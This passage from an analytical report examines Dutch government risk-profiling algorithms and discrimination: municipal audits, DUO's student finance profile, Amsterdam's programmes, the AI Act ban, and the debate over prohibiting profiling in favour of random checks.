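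Benaissa used the freedom of information law to request all reports since 2017 by the municipalities' data protection officers, the reports on information security, and the internal responses. Almere blacked out much of its material, and Tilburg had no finished data protection reports. The other documents showed that municipalities had incomplete records of what data they held and why. In 2018, Breda's data protection officer recommended that getting these basics right be the main priority, and repeated the advice in each of the next three years.

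Rotterdam also made progress, handling 77% of residents' requests about their data on time in 2020, up from 45% the year before. Benaissa still advised municipalities not to start using algorithms until their records were in order. An algorithm that works as designed can still give a wrong result if its data are out of date or unlawfully held.

### The municipal audit of 2025

In 2025 Bagchi contacted the same ten municipalities again, this time about algorithms. She requested every impact assessment and bias analysis for the risk profiling and fraud detection systems they had used in social services or enforcement since January 2022. An impact assessment should describe a system's purpose, legal basis, data and risks. The GDPR requires one when processing personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people.

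The law gave municipalities four weeks to decide, with a possible extension of two weeks.

| Municipality | Response |
|---|---|
| Nijmegen | Documents on time |
| Groningen | Documents within weeks |
| Amsterdam, Utrecht | Documents three to four months late |
| Rotterdam | No reply; some documents published after seven months |
| The Hague, Breda | No documents after more than six months |
| Tilburg | No impact assessments |
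| Eindhoven, Almere | Said they did not use such algorithms |

Bits of Freedom's annual review, *Our highlights* (2025), summarised this as nine out of ten municipalities supplying documents late or not at all. That is a poor result, but the figure combines different situations. If their answers were correct, Eindhoven and Almere had no algorithms covered by the request, and so no assessments to supply. Tilburg is a more serious case, because Bagchi says it did use such algorithms. The summary of Bagchi's report also counts two municipalities as meeting the deadline, while the main text names only Nijmegen.

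Eindhoven's answer deserves some suspicion because the city first wanted to suspend the request as too extensive, then said a month later that it used no algorithms of the requested type. Utrecht gave a more ordinary explanation for its delay, writing in its decision that the search had taken longer than expected and that it had also given interested parties an opportunity to respond (Gemeente Utrecht, 2025).

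Bagchi could examine documents on eleven algorithms or data analyses from Amsterdam, Groningen, Nijmegen and Utrecht. Seven were meant to detect rule-breaking and four to offer help, such as finding people with debts early or matching jobseekers with vacancies. Most were simple filters, for instance one that picked out people whose assets exceeded the welfare limit. None made a fully automated decision about a person.

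The documents revealed some serious legal problems. In its own notes on DIAFragma, a project to find people who might need financial support, Amsterdam wrote that staff were still looking for the legal basis and were acting ahead of legislation. Utrecht supplied documents on Zicht op Ondermijning, a project against organised crime that many municipalities used. The project relied on a mayor's general duty to maintain public order to justify processing data on debts, schooling, police contacts and relatives. Bagchi reasonably considered this too broad a basis for such intrusive processing.

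Other documents showed that careful evaluation is possible. Groningen reviews its welfare algorithm every year, weighing the extra irregularities the algorithm finds against the number of people investigated unnecessarily. The algorithm had flagged 24% of the cases in which the municipality later changed, paused or stopped a benefit. Bagchi calls this "only" 24%, but it could be a useful contribution, depending on how many people the algorithm wrongly flagged.

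Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), an algorithm meant to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate, casts more doubt on whether testing can solve the problem. The city consulted a council of residents, removed birth year and other information from the training data, and showed staff a yes-or-no result instead of a score so that the number would not sway them. It eventually stopped the project because it could not guarantee that the algorithm would not discriminate. The same documents stated that 95% of applications were unclear or incomplete, which led Bagchi to ask why the city had not first fixed the application process.

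### What the municipal audits can establish

The two audits are good evidence of weak accountability. If a municipality cannot find an impact assessment, residents and council members will have trouble finding out why it uses an algorithm and what could go wrong. The national algorithm register does not make up for this, because registration is voluntary. On 4 September 2025 it listed 1,074 algorithms, 662 of them municipal, but none from Breda or Nijmegen. Bits of Freedom's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025) calls for mandatory registration of high-impact algorithms and for impact assessments by all municipalities.

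The audits cannot show how often municipal algorithms discriminate. To measure that, a researcher would need to know who was selected, how selection differed between groups, and whether the municipality could justify the difference. Bagchi requested policy documents and received usable ones from only four municipalities. These municipalities were also the most forthcoming, so the systems she could examine may not be typical.

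Her finding that municipalities often use the most invasive systems on vulnerable people also needs some care because she had limited the request to social services and enforcement, where welfare recipients and residents of poor districts are especially likely to appear. The documents support her concern about these systems, but they do not show how municipalities treat poor residents compared with richer ones across all their algorithms. Bits of Freedom also cites Rotterdam's welfare fraud model, which Bagchi describes as discriminatory, and the foreign ministry's visa algorithm, but neither example gives a rate for municipalities as a whole.

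### DUO's fixed-rule profile

The case of the student finance agency DUO provides the kind of evidence that the municipal audits lack. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and from 2012 to 2023 DUO used a risk profile to help choose whose address to check. Staff then selected students for further investigation, which could include a home visit.

The profile scored students on their type of education, their age, and the distance between their address and their parents'. Scores were higher for vocational students than for university students, for younger students than for older ones, and for students who lived a short distance from their parents. People wrote these rules, and the profile did not learn from data.

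The criteria did not include origin, but they worked partly as proxies for it. Students with a non-European migration background were more likely to attend vocational education and to live near their parents. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation, examined data on more than 250,000 students and found that the profile gave this group higher risk scores. DUO had no adequate justification for the difference. The education minister apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, and in November the government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students.

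The number of students receiving compensation shows how many people a simple rule can affect when an agency applies it for over a decade, though it doesn't measure how many were selected because of their background. DUO's profile matters to the debate about the scope of the AI Act because a ban that covered only self-learning systems could have missed it.

### Amsterdam's Top400

Amsterdam's Top400 was a list of young people whom the city wanted to keep away from crime. The city had used an algorithm called ProKid+ to predict which young people were more likely to offend. A young person could therefore attract the authorities' attention because of a prediction, and might be stigmatised as a result.

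Bits of Freedom campaigned against Amsterdam's Top400 programme with lawyers from PILP, the documentary maker Nirit Peled and the researcher Fieke Jansen. They talked to the city and made videos to reach the affected communities. According to Bits of Freedom, Amsterdam dropped the programme at the end of 2025 after concluding that the policy was wrong. The two sides did not reach a settlement, and the families did not get the apology Bits of Freedom wanted.

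The city had already abandoned ProKid+. Bagchi reports that it did so because the risk of discrimination was too high, the same reason it stopped Smart Check. That explains why the algorithm ended, but not necessarily why the whole programme did, which by November 2025 had a new name, Veilig Alternatief ("Safe Alternative"). The campaign may well have helped to end the Top400, but the only account of its influence on the city comes from the campaigners.

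## The demand for a ban and the arguments against it

In a February 2021 article for EDRi, Bits of Freedom asked the Dutch government to prohibit discriminatory algorithms. It also wanted the EU's planned AI law to set red lines, meaning uses of AI that the law would forbid outright. Discrimination was already illegal, so a national ban on discriminatory algorithms would have added little unless somebody could identify them before they did harm. Nadia Benaissa of Bits of Freedom pointed to this difficulty that month, telling the broadcaster NOS that it was hard to rule out discrimination completely, NL Times reported.

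### From discriminatory algorithms to profiling algorithms

In its June paper for the Data Protection Authority, Bits of Freedom (2023) argued that organisations should not use technology whose decisions they cannot explain. It also wanted the AI Act to ban AI that seriously threatens human rights. A duty to explain decisions would have made it hard to use the opaque risk classification model, but would hardly have affected the student finance agency DUO, whose profile consisted of a few simple rules.

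The demand changed more in April 2024, when the government was consulting on algorithmic decisions in administrative law. Benaissa and Keskindemir's *Consultatie algoritmische besluitvorming in het bestuursrecht* (2024), a joint submission by Bits of Freedom and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, called in a heading for a ban on developing and using profiling algorithms. The text below the heading was narrower, asking public authorities to stop developing and using profiling algorithms and AI applications that carry a risk of discrimination.

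By June 2026 that qualification was gone, and Benaissa and Dallinga wrote in their title that the government must stop using profiling algorithms. This changed the demand only slightly, because by the 2024 reasoning every profiling algorithm carries some risk of discrimination, so the qualification had excluded very little.

Amnesty International moved in the same direction, calling in 2021 for a ban on nationality and ethnicity as risk criteria. In a briefing, Amnesty International (2023) also called for bans on using self-learning algorithms to implement policy and on "black box" algorithms, whose workings nobody can follow. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes much further, calling for a ban on all risk profiling systems in law enforcement, social security and migration, including those with fixed rules and those where a human makes the final decision.

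The narrower demands were easier to enforce, because an inspector can see whether nationality is on a list of indicators, but two cases are the best argument for a wider ban. The Tax Authority removed nationality from the childcare model in 2018, and the model still selected many of the same people. DUO's profile did not use origin or learn from data, so it would not have been covered by the ban on origin as a criterion or the ban on self-learning systems.

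Bits of Freedom's 2026 wording is broader still in one respect, because it is not limited to particular policy areas. Taken literally, it would cover the Tax Authority's rule that selects people who deduct home financing costs for the first time, which does not obviously harm anyone.

### The argument of 2024

Benaissa and Keskindemir first argue that profiling necessarily makes distinctions between people, because an algorithm sorts citizens into categories by their characteristics and attaches values to those categories. They are right, but not every distinction is discrimination. The Rathenau Instituut's *Non-discriminatie bij algoritmes* (2022), a message to parliament from an institute that studies technology and society, gives the example of a language requirement that fewer people of foreign nationality will meet but that may be justified for a particular job. The institute concluded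 that agencies could not guarantee zero discrimination, and that judging a distinction always requires considering its context and purpose.

The disagreement over justification became explicit when a working group of public bodies, researchers and civil society organisations drew up a Dutch guideline for profiling algorithms. According to the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme's *Principes voor profilering* (2026), the group agreed on much but not on indirect distinctions by race, a legal term that includes ethnic origin. The majority did not rule out that such a distinction could in theory be justified. Bits of Freedom, Amnesty International and Controle Alt Delete, an organisation that campaigns against ethnic profiling, held that in practice no justification exists for such distinctions in government risk profiling, and they did not want the guideline to leave room for one.

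The law partly supports the minority's case for a ban. A profile may never distinguish directly by race, and courts are very strict in testing whether indirect distinctions have a legitimate aim and use suitable and necessary means. Some system might still pass that test, so the minority needs evidence about what profiling achieves to show that such distinctions are never justified, not just rarely.

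The submission then argues that indirect discrimination often persists when an agency leaves out ethnicity. This is the strongest part of the argument, and the childcare and DUO cases both support it. In a more recent case, the probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. In February 2026 the justice inspectorate reported software errors, outdated data, and variables that could act as proxies for a migration background. The inspectorate found that the service had not met the conditions for justifying these variables, and the service immediately stopped using the algorithm.

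Amnesty International argues that removing the proxies as well does not work, because inequality affects so many parts of life that spending patterns, housing or missed medical appointments can all reveal something about a person's background. An agency that removed everything correlated with origin might have little left to predict with. But it can still measure the result, which weakens the conclusion that only a ban will help.

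The submission ends its argument by claiming that profiling algorithms regularly turn out to be ineffective, but it cites no evidence for this. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme makes the more careful claim that empirical evidence of their added value is often missing, especially in comparison with random checks. Missing evidence does not prove that a system fails, but it matters legally because an agency that cannot show that its profile works will struggle to show that the profile is suitable and necessary.

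Amnesty International makes the stronger scientific claim that nobody can reliably predict benefit fraud by an individual. One reason is that agencies have no dependable record of who committed fraud, so they train their systems on substitutes such as unintentional mistakes in applications. This is a good objection to calling the childcare model a fraud detector, but a weaker one if the purpose is to find mistakes before a payment goes out, since officials can check whether an application is correct. Amnesty also rejects comparison with random selection as too shallow a measure of success. It wants governments to show that the checks benefit society, not just that they catch more people.

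### What the AI Act forbids

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, and these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(d) comes closest to what Bits of Freedom wanted. It forbids AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence solely by profiling that person or assessing their personality traits. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

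The Data Protection Authority asked for views on this provision, and in April 2025 Amnesty International Nederland and Bits of Freedom (2025) urged it to read the prohibition broadly. They wanted "objective and verifiable facts" to mean a concrete, reasonable suspicion about an individual. A vague signal, or an entry about an unsuspected person on a police list, would not be enough. They also wanted the organisation using a system to have to prove that the system is lawful. The benefits scandal shows why, since parents who received blacked-out files could not have proved anything about the model.

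They worried that the word "solely" would let an agency escape the prohibition by adding a token human check. They relied on the SCHUFA judgment of 2023, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a risk score can itself be an automated decision if what follows depends mainly on the score. That judgment concerned the GDPR, so they were applying it to the AI Act by analogy. It is also unclear whether its reasoning covers systems like the childcare model, where the decision to review an application depended on the score but the official's decision on the application did not.

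Amnesty International Nederland and Bits of Freedom answer that any risk profiling significantly affects a person, even if no check follows. This seems too broad when a person's low score has no consequences. But the people the model selected often had their payments delayed before an official had looked at anything, and that effect seems significant.

The prohibition covers criminal offences, while the benefits office worked under administrative law. The two organisations argued that this need not be an obstacle, citing an example of a forbidden system for detecting tax fraud in the European Commission's guidelines on the prohibitions. In their view, that system resembles the risk classification model. By their account, the Commission considered that the example fell under both Article 5(1)(d) and the separate ban on social scoring. The comparison is weak in one respect, because tax fraud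 is a crime, whereas the childcare model scored the risk that an application was incorrect, and most incorrect applications involve no crime.

Fixed-rule systems may fall outside the AI Act. The two organisations said this was still unclear for profiles like DUO's, and feared that attention to the new law would distract the regulator from such systems. They stressed that a discriminatory system is illegal whether or not the AI Act covers it. *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), an article by the Dutch research organisation TNO, says many government algorithms fall outside the Act because they are relatively simple and do not learn.

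Systems that the Act classes as high-risk remain legal but must meet additional requirements. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these requirements. Once they apply, their effect will depend largely on how agencies classify their own systems. By 26 March 2026, agencies had labelled only 38 of the 1,392 algorithms in the national register as high-risk.

### The case for regulating risk selection

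The Data Protection Authority disagrees that profiling algorithms are always unlawful. According to its advice, which the government summarised in answers published by the Tweede Kamer, an agency may use automated risk selection without a specific legal basis under certain conditions. The agency may use the selection only to decide whether it needs to act, for example by asking a question or collecting information. Any consequences for the person must come after meaningful human intervention. The selection then falls outside the GDPR's prohibition on fully automated decisions, but it must still comply with other law, including the ban on discrimination.

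These conditions are strict enough that the childcare model would have had difficulty meeting them, because selection alone could delay a payment. But the conditions about human intervention do not solve the problem of unequal selection because, as Amnesty International points out, the system has already treated people differently by the time an official opens the file.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights takes a position between the regulator's advice and a ban. Its 2025 framework treats risk profiling as lawful only if an agency makes the greatest possible effort to prevent discrimination. The Institute wants legislation and binding supervision to enforce this.

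Two members of parliament, Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, have proposed a law, *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, that would require a qualitative and a quantitative test of every algorithm the government uses to build a risk profile. In their explanatory memorandum, they also write that profiling can make social provision more effective, efficient and affordable, and can counter the unlawful use of that provision.

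For now, agencies have the voluntary guideline, which the standards body NEN published in June 2026. Thirty-five organisations, including the Tax Authority, worked on it. One of its minimum requirements is a check for demographic parity. If 10% of the population has a migration background, roughly 10% of the people selected should have one too, and an agency must justify a large deviation or change its approach. This check would have flagged the childcare model, which heavily over-selected recipients without Dutch nationality.

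A deviation from parity is only a warning sign, since it may have a good explanation. A profile with perfect parity for migration background may also single out disabled people. Agencies need a legal basis to process data on ethnic origin, even for a test. Still, a compulsory test would give the public the figures that were missing for years in the benefits scandal, and it could apply to fixed rules as well as self-learning models. The remaining objection is that agencies have failed to follow rules before. TNO itself says that the guideline does not act as a referee.

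### Random checks and human selection

Under a ban, the government would still have to choose whom to check. Its main argument for risk selection is that it cannot check everyone, so it should look where mistakes are most likely. If a profile works, the government also checks fewer people who have done nothing wrong for each mistake it finds.

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people receive a benefit, 1,000 of them belong to a minority, and 5% of each group make a mistake. The agency can check people at random or use a profile to select 500 people. Of those selected with the profile, 15% have made a mistake, but 200 belong to the minority.

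| | 500 random checks | 500 profiled checks | 1,500 random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes found | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| Needless checks, everyone | 475 | 425 | 1,425 |
| Needless checks, minority | about 48 | 170 | about 143 |

The profile triples the number of mistakes found and reduces needless checks overall, but it more than triples needless checks for the minority. Finding the same 75 mistakes through random checks would take three times as many staff hours, and most of the extra burden would fall on the majority. The minority would still face fewer needless checks than under the profile. Whether the saving is worth the unequal burden is a political question. It arises only if the profile is really this much better than chance, which nobody outside the agency can tell without published results.

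Random checks are also easy to explain, and they produce data that do not depend on earlier suspicions, which helps prevent feedback loops. Profiling might even reduce compliance, because people outside the profile may take more risks if they expect to escape checks. The legal scholar Carolus Grütters has suggested to the State Commission, as a compromise, that the law should prescribe random samples unless an agency can show that these are impossible and that its own selection does not discriminate.

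An agency can also check the same detail for everyone, for instance by comparing each person's declared income with the employer's figure. A mismatch is a fact about that person's file, not a prediction based on what similar people have done. This is practical only where reliable data exist, and it may require the government to link more data about everyone, which Bits of Freedom has separate reasons to oppose.

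Leaving officials to choose whom to investigate would be a poor alternative to profiling algorithms. The cabinet argued in a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2019) that human judgement is not neutral either, and that patterns in data can expose existing prejudice. The benefits office's investigation of every applicant with Ghanaian nationality began with such a human decision. If a ban merely returned these choices to officials, the discrimination could continue with fewer records of it.

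### The State Commission's call for a halt

In May 2026 Bits of Freedom's demand gained official support. The State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which the government had set up partly because of the benefits scandal, called on the government to stop current and planned uses of data-driven profiling. Parliament had originally wanted the commission to consider only a ban on using ethnicity to fight fraud. The commission replied that the law already left very little room for using ethnicity this way, and examined profiling as a whole.

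NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) described the recommendation as a temporary halt until safeguards are in place. The commission went further in its report, recommending random checks or checks on everyone instead of profiling. If the government decides to continue profiling anyway, the commission's conditions require it to show that each use is necessary and proportionate, publish its reasoning, and test beforehand that the profile has no directly or indirectly discriminatory effects. The commission also wanted a central supervisor to review profiles before use, because separate agencies may each consider their own profile reasonable without noticing that they are all checking the same people.

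The commission supported collecting personal data to expose inequality, if the people concerned consented. It was more sceptical of profiling meant to help people, because agencies have little control over how others later use the data, and supposed help can turn into punishment.

The commission's report adds more authority than new evidence to the demand for a ban. The commission assessed profiling against principles of good government and drew on known cases. It did not measure how often profiles discriminate or compare their results with those of random checks. But it did find a large gap between the standards in the draft guideline and what agencies do. This gap supports halting systems that have not passed a proper test, even for readers who doubt that every profile necessarily discriminates.

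The commission repeated its advice in its final report in June, according to Advalvas' *'Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude'* (2026). A Senate committee discussed both reports with the commission's former members on 29 September, according to Eerste Kamer's *Gesprek over tegengaan discriminatie en racisme* (2026). On 14 October, the interior minister was still discussing the planning of the cabinet's reply in a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (2026).
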